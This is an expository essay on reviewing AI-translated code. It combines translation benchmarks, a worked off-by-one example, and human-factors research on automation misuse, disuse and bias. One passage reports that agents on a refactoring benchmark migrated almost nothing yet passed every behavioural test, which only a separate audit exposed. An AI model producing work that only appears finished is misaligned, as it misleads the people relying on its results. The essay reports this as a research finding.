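# Misuse and disuse of automation in the review of AI-translated code, and what confidence highlighting does to them

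## Reviewing code that a machine has translated

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it behaves the same. The original is the source code and the result is the target code. Engineers used to write the target code themselves, but increasingly a language model writes it and an engineer reviews it, deciding what to accept and what to change. The reviewer can fail by letting wrong code through or by discarding code that was right. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with machines, described both failures in general terms and named them misuse and disuse of automation. Some translation tools use confidence highlighting, which colours the parts of the code where the model's confidence was lowest, in the hope that reviewers will look there first.

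### Why organisations translate code

Many of the programs to be translated are old. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, interviewed eleven software engineers at their own company, one of whom maintained an application "written before I was born". COBOL, a business language designed in 1959, supports more than 40% of online banking systems, according to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published in October 2026. Few people still know it well. Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOL-Coder*, surveyed only three experienced COBOL developers because such developers were hard to recruit. Rewriting a COBOL system by hand is also slow. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent about $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming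 Languages*, cite this case as a reason to automate the work.

Security is the other common motive. A programmer working in C must release every piece of memory by hand, and a slip can crash the program or give an attacker a way in. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects many of these slips before the program ever runs. Bun (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, lists a run of memory crashes and leaks as its reason for leaving Zig, a language that also leaves memory to the programmer. (Bun is a tool for running JavaScript.)

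Older translation tools apply rules that experts write by hand, one for each construct and library function. The rules take a long time to write, and the output is often hard to read. A neural model instead learns from existing code how to match constructs and functions across languages, and its output usually looks like code a person wrote.

### A translation with one wrong line

Suppose a bank keeps its account numbers in ascending order and looks them up with this Java function:

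```java
static int find(int[] ids, int size, int target) {
    int low = 0;
    int high = size - 1;
    while (low <= high) {
        int mid = low + (high - low) / 2;
        if (ids[mid] == target) return mid;
        if (ids[mid] < target) low = mid + 1;
        else high = mid - 1;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The function looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. It returns the number's position, or -1 if the number is missing. Positions count from zero, so the last position in a list of four is 3, and `high` therefore starts at `size - 1`. A model translates the function into Python:

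```python
def find(ids, size, target):
    low = 0
    high = size
    while low <= high:
        mid = low + (high - low) // 2
        if ids[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if ids[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The third line has `size` where the Java has `size - 1`. An engineer in a 2022 study of AI-supported code translation reported a similar error. Python compiles the function without an error, and the line looks plausible, partly because `high = size` is correct in another common version of the same search, where the loop runs while `low < high`.

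Given the list 3, 8, 15, 21, both functions find 8 at position 1 and return -1 for 10. For 30, the Java function returns -1, but the Python function tries to read position 4, which does not exist, and halts with an error. If the list holds exactly `size` numbers, the translation fails only when the target is larger than everything on the list or the list is empty. A bank that checks each new, higher account number against the existing ones would hit the error at once, while one that only looks up existing customers might run the code for years without seeing it.

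### From a probability to a red mark

A neural model writes the Python one token at a time. A token is a small unit of code, such as a word, a symbol or part of one, so `size - 1` is about three tokens. At each step, the model uses the Java function and the Python written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. In the simplest procedure, greedy decoding, the program appends the most probable token and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. A token's generation probability is the probability the model gave it at the step when it was chosen.

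In the example, the model has written `high = size`, and the next token could be a line break or a minus sign. Suppose the model gives the line break a probability of 0.90 and the minus sign 0.08 (the numbers are invented). Greedy decoding picks the more probable token, the line break, so the translation omits the `- 1`, and the mistake has a generation probability of 0.90.

The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps. If x is the Java function and y₁ to yₙ are the Python tokens, then

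P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

If each of sixty tokens has a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole sequence is about 0.55. A long function therefore has a low overall probability even when every token was nearly certain, and a reviewer cannot tell from that one number where to look.

This procedure does not run the code. A generation probability measures how strongly the model's training and the preceding text favour a token, and experiments are needed to show how well it tracks correctness. The way TransCoder was trained gives at least one reason for caution. Lachaux and colleagues trained the model on C++, Java and Python code from public projects, without pairs of matching programs. It learned to fill in hidden tokens, to repair scrambled functions, and to translate functions into another language and back. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests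 for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) points out that this kind of training can give too weak a signal to separate tokens that differ in meaning but often appear in similar contexts. For example, both `size` and `size - 1` are common after `high =`.

A designer turns the probabilities into marks by picking a cut-off and colouring every token whose probability falls below it. Weisz and colleagues built such a prototype on TransCoder, with the Java on the left and the Python on the right. Low-confidence tokens appeared in red, and hovering over one showed its score. The translation was real model output and had no syntax errors, but a mistranslated loop returned wrong values.

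Suppose the cut-off is 0.70 and the model gave 0.60 to `//`, Python's sign for whole-number division. The tool then colours `//`, even though that operator is correct, and leaves the faulty `high = size` plain. Omissions are also hard to highlight, because the doubtful choice in the third line was the line break, which cannot be coloured. Tools that mark whole lines can avoid this problem by scoring each line on its least probable token, including the line break, but the faulty line would score 0.90 and still go unmarked.

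### What a review checks and what a test checks

In a code review, an engineer reads a proposed change before it joins the product. The change is usually shown as a diff, which sets old and new code side by side and highlights the differences. *Evaluating Human-AI Partnership for LLM-based Code Migration* (M, Omidvar-Tehrani and Anubhai, 2024) examines an Amazon migration tool in which the reviewer approves or rejects each change separately. A reviewer can notice almost anything, including a misunderstood purpose or an unhandled error case, but only by paying attention in the right place. To catch the fault in `find`, the reviewer must read the third line together with the loop condition in the fourth.

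A unit test runs one function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Lachaux and colleagues measured accuracy with such tests, counting a translation as correct if it returned the same output as a reference version for every test input. Comparing the text would have misled them, because only 3.1% of TransCoder's C++ to Java translations matched the reference exactly, while 60.9% passed the tests.

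Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. The faulty `find` passes tests on 8 and 10 and fails a test on 30. If the bank's Java tests include a number beyond the end of the list, a faithful translation of those tests will expose the error, but the tests need translating too. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) examines that step by having three coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and revise their own work, translate test suites from C++ to Rust. On average the suites kept their strength, but 58% of the time the new suite covered fewer edge cases than the old. In 55% of projects it also caught fewer "mutants", which are copies of the program with a small deliberate fault, such as `size` in place of `size - 1`.

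Behavioural tests miss some defects. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tested agents on moving whole projects to new languages or frameworks. In 30 runs, across seven of the eight models, the agent migrated almost nothing but passed every behavioural test because the old code still worked. Only a separate audit of how the code was built caught these failures.

### How often translators get it right

TransCoder, now outdated, correctly translated 35.0% of short Java functions into Python on its first attempt, and 68.7% in at least one of 25 attempts. The choice of languages mattered as much as the number of attempts. First-attempt accuracy was lowest when translating from Python to Java, at 24.7%, and highest from Java to C++, at 80.9%.

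Language models do much better on pieces of that size. Dau and colleagues tested COBOL to Java translation on small programming exercises, where OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B got 89.5% right and the older GPT-4o got 85.3%. Neither was a leading model by 2026. The compilation figures matter more to a reviewer. GPT-oss-120B's translations compiled 98.6% of the time, so about nine in every hundred compiled but were still wrong, like the Python `find`.

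Machine translation from C to Rust has improved quickly. On *CRUST-Bench*, a set of 100 C projects released by Anirudh Khatry and colleagues in 2025, OpenAI's o1 solved 15% at the first try and 37% with feedback from the compiler and the tests. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) had an agent translate each project and then test its own work against the C original. They left out 13 projects whose tests no translation into safe Rust could pass. The agent solved 56 of the other 87 without seeing the benchmark's tests, and 82 when it could see them. Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects that it solved only when it could see the tests. In 21 of them, the test expected something the C program never did, and the other five were real translation errors. By that count, 77 of the 87 translations were faithful. The same system passed 325 of 338 cases on a second benchmark,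 but this is less impressive than it looks because 128 of those cases are build variants of a single program.

The failures that Schesch and Ernst list mostly involve incomplete copying or unusual input. In twelve cases, all variants of one cryptographic program, the Rust copied only part of the data it should have, such as the first 16 of 32 bytes. In nine more, the two versions behaved differently on unusual input, such as an over-long line or a stray zero byte. The Rust behaviour was arguably better in those nine cases, but the reviewer still has to find out whether anyone depends on the old behaviour. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) used repeated repair to raise GPT-4o's success rate on 2,653 C programs from 54% to 80%, but found that some classes of vulnerability carried over into the Rust.

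Readable output is not necessarily accurate. On 50 samples from *CRUST-Bench*, *SACTOR* (2026) reports an average success rate of 85% for Rust that follows the C closely and 52% for idiomatic Rust, which is more pleasant to review.

Translating whole programs remains hard. In the first version of Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), models rebuilt 40 programs in other languages, ten of them from COBOL to Java, and the results were run against tests the models had not seen. As of 29 October 2026, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.83% of the tests. Only Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced any of the 120 command-line migrations, and it reproduced six. Narrower trials have produced stronger results. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, ran generated Java against the COBOL original for three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines and found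 no mismatch in any accepted test. On the program closest to production code, those tests reached 91.9% of the branches, the points where a program can go one way or another, and left the rest unchecked. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, identifies business logic, arithmetic precision and behaviour in production as the hard part of migrating COBOL. The developers whom Dau and colleagues surveyed also named file errors and the ability to restart a failed overnight job.

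Companies have still used AI to translate large codebases. Bun's creator, whose team works for Anthropic, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the move to Rust, which covered about 535,000 lines in eleven days according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). The checking took longer. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, observed in late July that Bun had published no release since 12 May, two days before the rewrite ended. By the end of October, Botmonster Tech listed it among the projects that had replaced working code. Anthropic has also moved its Messages API, the interface through which other software calls its models, from Python to Rust. Smith (2026), in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, concludes that generating code is becoming easier than proving it works. At GitHub, Toub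 (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a port that produced 800,000 lines of production Rust. An engineer reading 200 lines an hour would need 4,000 hours to read it once.

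## Use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

An engineer who cannot spend 4,000 hours reading a translation has to take some of it on trust. Pilots, train drivers and plant operators had to decide how far to trust machines long before programmers did. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley, who worked at the cockpit equipment maker Honeywell, reviewed the research on such decisions in *Humans and Automation* (1997). According to *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an unsigned 2026 summary of the article, their evidence came from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine. They defined automation as a machine performing a function that a person used to perform, and treated it as a matter of degree.

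They define use as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the operator monitors it badly or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit abuse when they automate a function or introduce the automation without due regard for how well the people working with it will perform.

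These definitions leave open how much reliance is too much. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) propose that a rational person relies on an aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. They call it disuse to refuse the aid in that situation, and misuse to rely on it when one's own judgement would do better.

A machine's reliability alone doesn't determine whether someone is misusing it. Suppose a machine gets a job wrong 5% of the time, and a careful person gets it wrong 2% of the time but takes ten minutes longer. If a mistake takes 100 minutes to fix, the expected loss is 5 minutes for the machine and 12 for the person (2 for mistakes and 10 for the extra work), so the machine is the better choice. If a mistake takes 1,000 minutes to fix, the expected loss is 50 minutes for the machine and 30 for the person,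 so the person should do the job.

### What leads people to use automation

According to Parasuraman and Riley, trust, mental workload and risk all influence whether operators use automation, but these factors interact, and people differ so much that use is hard to predict. The 2026 summary cites two studies that found no relation between people's attitudes to automation and how much they relied on it. It also reports that operators name heavy workload as a reason to automate, yet when experimenters made a task harder, people's use of automation often did not change. Deciding whether and how to use an aid also takes effort, which Parasuraman and Riley call cognitive overhead. This effort can deter people from using an aid that would have helped them, and people who are already busy have the least attention to spare for the decision.

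People tend to hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than they trust their own skill. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this in the early 1990s with a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice, which participants ran for two hours a day over three days. Each of the plant's three subsystems could run automatically or by hand, and participants could switch at any time. One subsystem failed occasionally. An earlier theory held that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly, which implied that people might take over by hand and later switch back.

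Dzindolet and colleagues recount that some participants favoured manual control and others favoured automation, and that most kept to their choice for the whole session, even after failures. Habit can evidently keep people relying on a machine, or refusing it, after the evidence has changed. If someone leaves the automation on after a failure, an observer therefore cannot conclude that the person weighed the failure and thought it minor.

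### Misuse

In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the case as an example of people trusting automation when they should not. Parasuraman and Riley use flight-simulation experiments as their example. People detected over 70% of engine malfunctions when they watched the gauges themselves, but far fewer when a computer monitored the gauges and they had other tasks.

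The best known of these experiments are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two studies with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first of the two, with 24 adults. Each participant had to keep a target centred with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervise four gauges, all at once on one screen. A computer corrected most of the gauge pointers that drifted out of range. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

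Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. All participants knew that the computer was fallible and that they had to catch what it missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, participants with the changing computer caught more of the missed faults, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80%. Participants with the steady computer continued to catch few of them. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, they improved but never caught up with the other group. Whether the steady computer missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference.

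The researchers had expected something like this, reasoning that people who see a machine behave the same way each time form a view of it early and stop questioning it. The 1993 paper also reports that when supervising the gauges was the only task, people detected the faults the computer missed very efficiently, whatever the computer's pattern. The lapse therefore depended on competition for attention as well as on the machine's steadiness.

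Parasuraman and Riley therefore list workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how visible its state is as influences on monitoring. The automation's state was hard to see in the experiment because the green light stayed on during the faults that the participant had to catch. The 2026 summary reports that briefly handing a task back to the operator improves monitoring afterwards.

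Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied a related problem they named automation bias, the habit of using a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for the evidence and weighing it. It can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or even when other information contradicts it.

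*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

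Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same unannounced events. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the screen.

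Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. By Skitka's figures, the aid raised the score by about 0.13 correct responses per event on the 88 events where it was right, and lowered it by about 0.52 per event on the 12 where it was wrong. If students had behaved the same way at other error rates, the gains and losses would have balanced when the aid was wrong on about one event in five. This rough estimate treats all errors as equally serious, which they would not be in an aircraft.

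In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Three made no significant difference to either kind of error: adding a second person, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, and telling students during training that they must verify. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, compared with ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. This may be because trained students can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when the automation misses an event.

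### Disuse

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often produce them by ignoring the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs at all. A detector has to have a threshold. A low one catches more real hazards and raises more false alarms, while a high one does the opposite. If b is the base rate, h the share of real hazards that set off the alarm, and f the share of safe occasions that set it off, then the probability that an alarm is genuine is

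P(hazard | alarm) = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose a hazard is present on one occasion in 1,000, and the alarm catches 99% of hazards and sounds on 1% of safe occasions. Despite this accuracy, only 9% of its alarms are genuine, because safe occasions are so much more common. If the designer raises the threshold until the alarm catches 90% of hazards and sounds on 0.1% of safe occasions, 47% of its alarms are genuine, but it misses one hazard in ten instead of one in a hundred.

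Operators who hear mostly false alarms respond slowly, stop responding, or disable the alarm. Parasuraman and Riley cite the 1987 collision at Chase, Maryland, in which a Conrail freight crew ran past a signal into the path of an Amtrak passenger train. Someone had taped over a warning whistle in the freight locomotive's cab. Parasuraman and Riley suggest that operators might trust alarms that show how likely the danger is more than alarms that are only on or off.

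People also reject aids that sound no alarms. Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of an army base, each shown for three-quarters of a second. A computer routine, the "contrast detector", also classified each picture, and in one study the students saw its result before answering. Their error rate was 0.27 on pictures the detector got wrong and 0.13 on pictures it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as more misuse than disuse. That interpretation is open to question, because anyone who gives a useful aid any weight will err more often when the aid is wrong, even if the weight is exactly right.

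In other studies the students gave their own answer first and then saw the detector's. At the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly selected pictures, and each correct answer earned a 50-cent cafeteria coupon. Among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In one experiment, nearly a quarter of the participants explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

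Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that the order made the difference. A person who sees the machine's answer first can adopt it without much thought, whereas someone who has already committed to an answer has a position to defend. They rightly call the evidence indirect, since the studies differed in more than order. The study that showed the verdict first measured errors on each picture, while the others measured a single choice at the end.

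*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of how students' trust in an automated aid changed. The students initially assumed the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless someone had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

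Telling people that a contrast detector can mistake a shadow for a soldier makes its errors less alarming, because they no longer suggest that the detector is useless. But the explanation does not make the detector more accurate, so it can reduce students' disuse of a good detector and also keep them relying on a bad one. It would be more useful if it helped people recognise the pictures on which the detector was likely to fail.

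### How abuse leads to misuse and disuse

Many aircraft have a sensor that detects whether the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. Other systems use it to block actions that would be dangerous in flight, such as reversing the engines' thrust. If the sensor fails during a landing, it can block those controls when the pilot needs them. The designer decided in advance when to block them, and the pilot cannot overrule that decision even with the runway in view. Parasuraman and Riley use this example to argue that automation moves human error from the operator to the designer instead of removing it.

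Their example of abuse by managers is a 1996 collision at Gaithersburg, Maryland, in which an automatically controlled Washington Metro train ran into a parked one in winter weather. The transit authority's policy of refusing its drivers manual control in bad weather contributed to the crash.

Designers tend to automate whatever is technically convenient or saves money, and leave the rest to the operator. This can lead to misuse, because the remaining job is often to watch a machine that seldom fails. The gauge experiments suggest that people do this job badly when they have other work. Giving the machine more authority worsens the problem unless it also provides more feedback, because an operator who cannot see what a system is doing has little chance of stepping in. Parasuraman and Riley describe such a machine as "strong but silent".

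Abuse can lead to disuse through the choice of alarm threshold. A designer who fears blame for a missed hazard has a reason to set the threshold low, which gives the operator more false alarms. If the operator responds by taping over the speaker, an investigator will find disuse, but the designer's setting made it likely.

Managers may respond to disuse by giving the operator less control. In both the Conrail and Gaithersburg cases, authority passed to automation because someone judged operators untrustworthy. The Conrail crew had given cause for such a judgement, and the Gaithersburg case shows the harm it can do. Parasuraman and Riley favour keeping the operator involved and in charge, even where full automation could do a particular function better, because only a person can be responsible for the safety of the system. Their argument is partly about responsibility, so evidence about error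 rates could not settle it alone.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Much of the research above attributes misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little. Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, reviewed this work and found that researchers used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine.

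They describe trust as one step in a sequence. Information and experience produce beliefs about a machine, and those beliefs produce trust. Trust leads to an intention to rely on the machine, which leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect each step. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but leave it on because other tasks need attention.

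Skitka found a gap of that kind. Her aided students estimated, on average, that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Errors were more strongly linked to feelings of responsibility. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, especially commission errors, where the correlation was 0.66.

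Moderate trust on a questionnaire therefore cannot show that people rely on a machine to the right degree. Researchers still disagree about what automation bias is. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish an account based on mental shortcuts from one based on overtrust. Shortcuts explain Skitka's averages more easily than overtrust does, because her students did not overrate the aid.

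Lee and See describe the match between trust and a machine's abilities in three ways. Calibration is whether the level of trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's abilities justify, and distrust is less. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If a machine is right 60% of the time on some jobs and 99% on others, and an operator's trust moves only from 80% to 85%, resolution is poor even though the average is about right. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular part or function. For example, a pilot might rely on an autopilot to hold altitude but watch it closely during an approach.

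These distinctions matter because a designer can improve one without improving the others. A notice that a machine is right 80% of the time may correct a person's overall level of trust, but it does not show which fifth of the work to check.

### Whether complacency is the operator's fault

The word "complacency" in the title of the 1993 paper sounds like a criticism. In 2000, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Neville Moray, who had worked on the pasteurisation experiments, argued that this criticism was often undeserved. An operator with several tasks cannot watch all of them continuously, so they have to sample, and they should look less often at whatever fails less often. Even an operator who samples perfectly will miss some failures. To show that an operator is complacent, a researcher must work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often than that.

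In the gauge experiment, a fault that the computer missed lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch one in three. Glancing every ten seconds would catch them all, but it would take 60 glances per block instead of 20. With the better computer, which missed two faults per block, the 40 extra glances would catch only 1.3 more faults on average. A participant could reasonably spend that attention on the fuel tanks instead, but anyone who counted only the faults the participant missed would call this complacent. The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, though they also told them to supervise the computer.

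Other results fit this defence less well. With the worse computer, which missed seven faults per block, the same 40 glances would catch 4.7 more. A person who weighed effort against benefit should have watched that computer more closely, but participants with the steady computer did about equally badly at either rate. This is weak evidence, because the 24 participants were divided among the conditions, and a real difference could easily go unnoticed in such small groups.

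The number of faults is also unlikely to explain why operators detected faults better when the computer's reliability varied, since the average failure rate was the same in the constant and variable conditions. Operators may still have been acting sensibly, because a varying record gives them more reason to keep looking. Researchers need to know where people looked, as well as how many faults they detected, to distinguish this explanation from a lapse of attention.

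Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, accept much of the objection. They say complacency requires monitoring that falls below some standard or optimal level and observably affects performance, so a missed failure alone is not enough. They point to experiments that measured monitoring directly. In one type, an aid diagnoses a fault in a simulated plant, and the researchers record which readings a person opens before accepting the diagnosis. The researchers know which readings would confirm the diagnosis, so they can count how many the person skipped.

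Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention and people favour the manual tasks. They argue that automation bias depends on related processes, since a person may fail to look for contrary evidence or may look at it without taking it in. Experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure complacency. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is slightly stronger than Skitka's results support, since one kind of training reduced commission errors by about a third.

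This reply is a better answer to the charge of blaming operators than to the question of what the right standard is. Someone still has to decide how serious a missed fault is compared with a neglected fuel tank, and in real workplaces people rarely agree on this. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied computer support in health care, object to the term "over-reliance" on similar grounds. They argue that it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, when several mechanisms can lead a person to miss what an alerting system missed. For example, if an organisation has given an operator too many tasks, telling the operator to be more careful will not solve the problem.

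## What counts as misuse or disuse in a code review

The amount of checking a translation needs can vary by line, since a reviewer may sensibly accept most of a function and rewrite one line. The natural unit for judging misuse and disuse is therefore a single line of target code, together with the source code it replaces.

### Four outcomes for one line

A translated line is wrong if it makes the program behave differently from the source on an input the program has to handle. A line that reproduces a bug in the source is right as a translation, even if someone should later fix the bug. If the model leaves out a source line that mattered, the omission counts as a wrong line, because a reviewer who accepts the translation also accepts the omission.

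The reviewer either accepts a line or rejects it by deleting it, rewriting it or sending it back.

| | Reviewer accepts the line | Reviewer rejects the line |
|---|---|---|
| The line is right | The translation saves work | Possible over-rejection |
| The line is wrong | Possible over-acceptance | The review catches the fault |

Over-acceptance means letting through a wrong line that a warranted check would have caught. Over-rejection means discarding, rewriting or needlessly rechecking a correct line.

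It is not always obvious which line is wrong. In the bank's `find` function, the third line departs from the Java, but an engineer could also repair the function by adding the condition `low < size` to the loop in the fourth line. Researchers who score a review line by line have to settle such cases beforehand and give credit for either repair.

### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

Misuse and disuse describe how a person decides, so either can occur without doing damage, and a bug can ship when neither has occurred. Suppose one engineer compares the third line of `find` with the Java and works through the loop by hand, but picks a target that does not expose the fault. A second engineer scrolls past another function without reading it, and every line happens to be right. The first engineer lets a bug into the product, but the second misused the translation by relying on it more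 than its record warranted.

Counts of shipped bugs are therefore a poor measure of misuse. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, 99.1% said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Even careful reviewers will do that eventually if they review enough code. People who said they read generated code carefully reported fewer such cases (a rank correlation of −0.53). This result is more informative, although it relies on people's ratings of their own care and their own mistakes.

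A similar difficulty arises in experiments. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, had 385 participants review a change that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. They may have checked less and relied on a shortcut, as the researchers had hypothesised, or they may have checked just as hard but found the fault harder to see. The decisions alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

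Research on AI advice usually defines appropriate reliance as following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition fails to separate two errors, misjudging how often the AI is right in general and misjudging whether to follow it in a particular case. The definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. In several experiments with that pattern, however, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying too much.

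### When a check is worth making

A reviewer decides whether to check a line before knowing whether it is wrong, so a fair standard can use only what the reviewer could have known at that moment. Let p be the chance that the line is wrong, q the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss if the error ships, and c the cost of the check, with L and c in the same unit. On average a check saves p × q × L, so it is worth making when

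p × q × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (q × L).

Suppose comparing a line with its source takes half a minute and finds 60% of errors, and an error that ships takes 120 minutes to trace and repair. The threshold for checking a line is an error probability of 0.5 / (0.6 × 120), or about 0.7%. If 1% of lines are wrong, checking 1,000 of them takes 500 minutes and catches six of the ten errors, which saves 720 minutes. The other four errors ship, but they don't count as over-acceptance, because the reviewer made every check that was worth making.

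The same rule shows when to stop. After one check that finds nothing, the chance that a line is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.4%. That is below the threshold, so a second look is the needless rechecking that counts as over-rejection. (This assumes the second check would be as good as the first at finding what remains, which is generous if the same person makes both.)

For a payment routine, L is much larger. If correcting accounts and answering customers after an error would take 6,000 minutes, the threshold drops to about 0.014%, or one line in 7,200. Almost every line is then worth checking, and most are worth checking twice, preferably by another person the second time. For a throwaway script that runs once and has easily inspected output, an error might waste two minutes. The threshold rises to 42%, and the engineer may as well run the script and see whether it works. Only 25.0% of the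 respondents to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and whether the rest were misusing the tool depends on what they were building.

In objecting to the word "complacency", Inagaki and Moray called for a standard of this kind. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* offers one for a flight simulation. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and compares how participants divided theirs with the way that has the lowest penalty.

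The rule is harder to apply to real work than the arithmetic suggests. Reviewers seldom know p for a particular line, and a confidence score helps only if it tracks how often lines are wrong. Checks are not independent, as the third and fourth lines of `find` show. The reviewer also usually bears c, while the employer or its customers bear L, so a reviewer with a deadline can have good personal reasons to skip a check even when skipping it leaves the organisation worse off.

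### Hard cases

Whether an engineer can reasonably accept a translation unread because its tests pass depends on how many errors the tests catch. Running them takes little effort and can change whether reading is worthwhile. If 20 lines in 1,000 are wrong and the tests expose 16 of them, which the engineer fixes, the chance that any other line is wrong is about 0.4%. That is below the 0.7% threshold, so the engineer may reasonably skip the reading. If the tests expose only ten, the chance is about 1%, and accepting the rest unread is misuse. On a branch that no test runs, the chance is still 2%. For the payment routine, even 0.4% is almost thirty times the threshold, so accepting it unread is still misuse.

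Practitioners say they are wary of tests as evidence for AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what they consider sufficient to approve a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2% named reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. They also put less weight on test coverage when the change was AI-written. This caution makes most sense when the same model wrote both the code and the tests, because one misunderstanding of the source could then affect both.

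Rewriting correct code is over-rejection only if the engineer replaces it because they believe it is wrong. An engineer who renames `ids` to `account_numbers` so that colleagues can follow the function has accepted the code's behaviour and made it easier to read. Such a rewrite is worthwhile if the time it saves later readers outweighs the time it takes and the risk of breaking working code. Edits alone therefore do not show how many lines a reviewer thought were wrong. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, a 2026 analysis of 53,600 edits, found that 56% of the edit snapshots changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality and 10% adapted it to the developer's intent without changing its function much.

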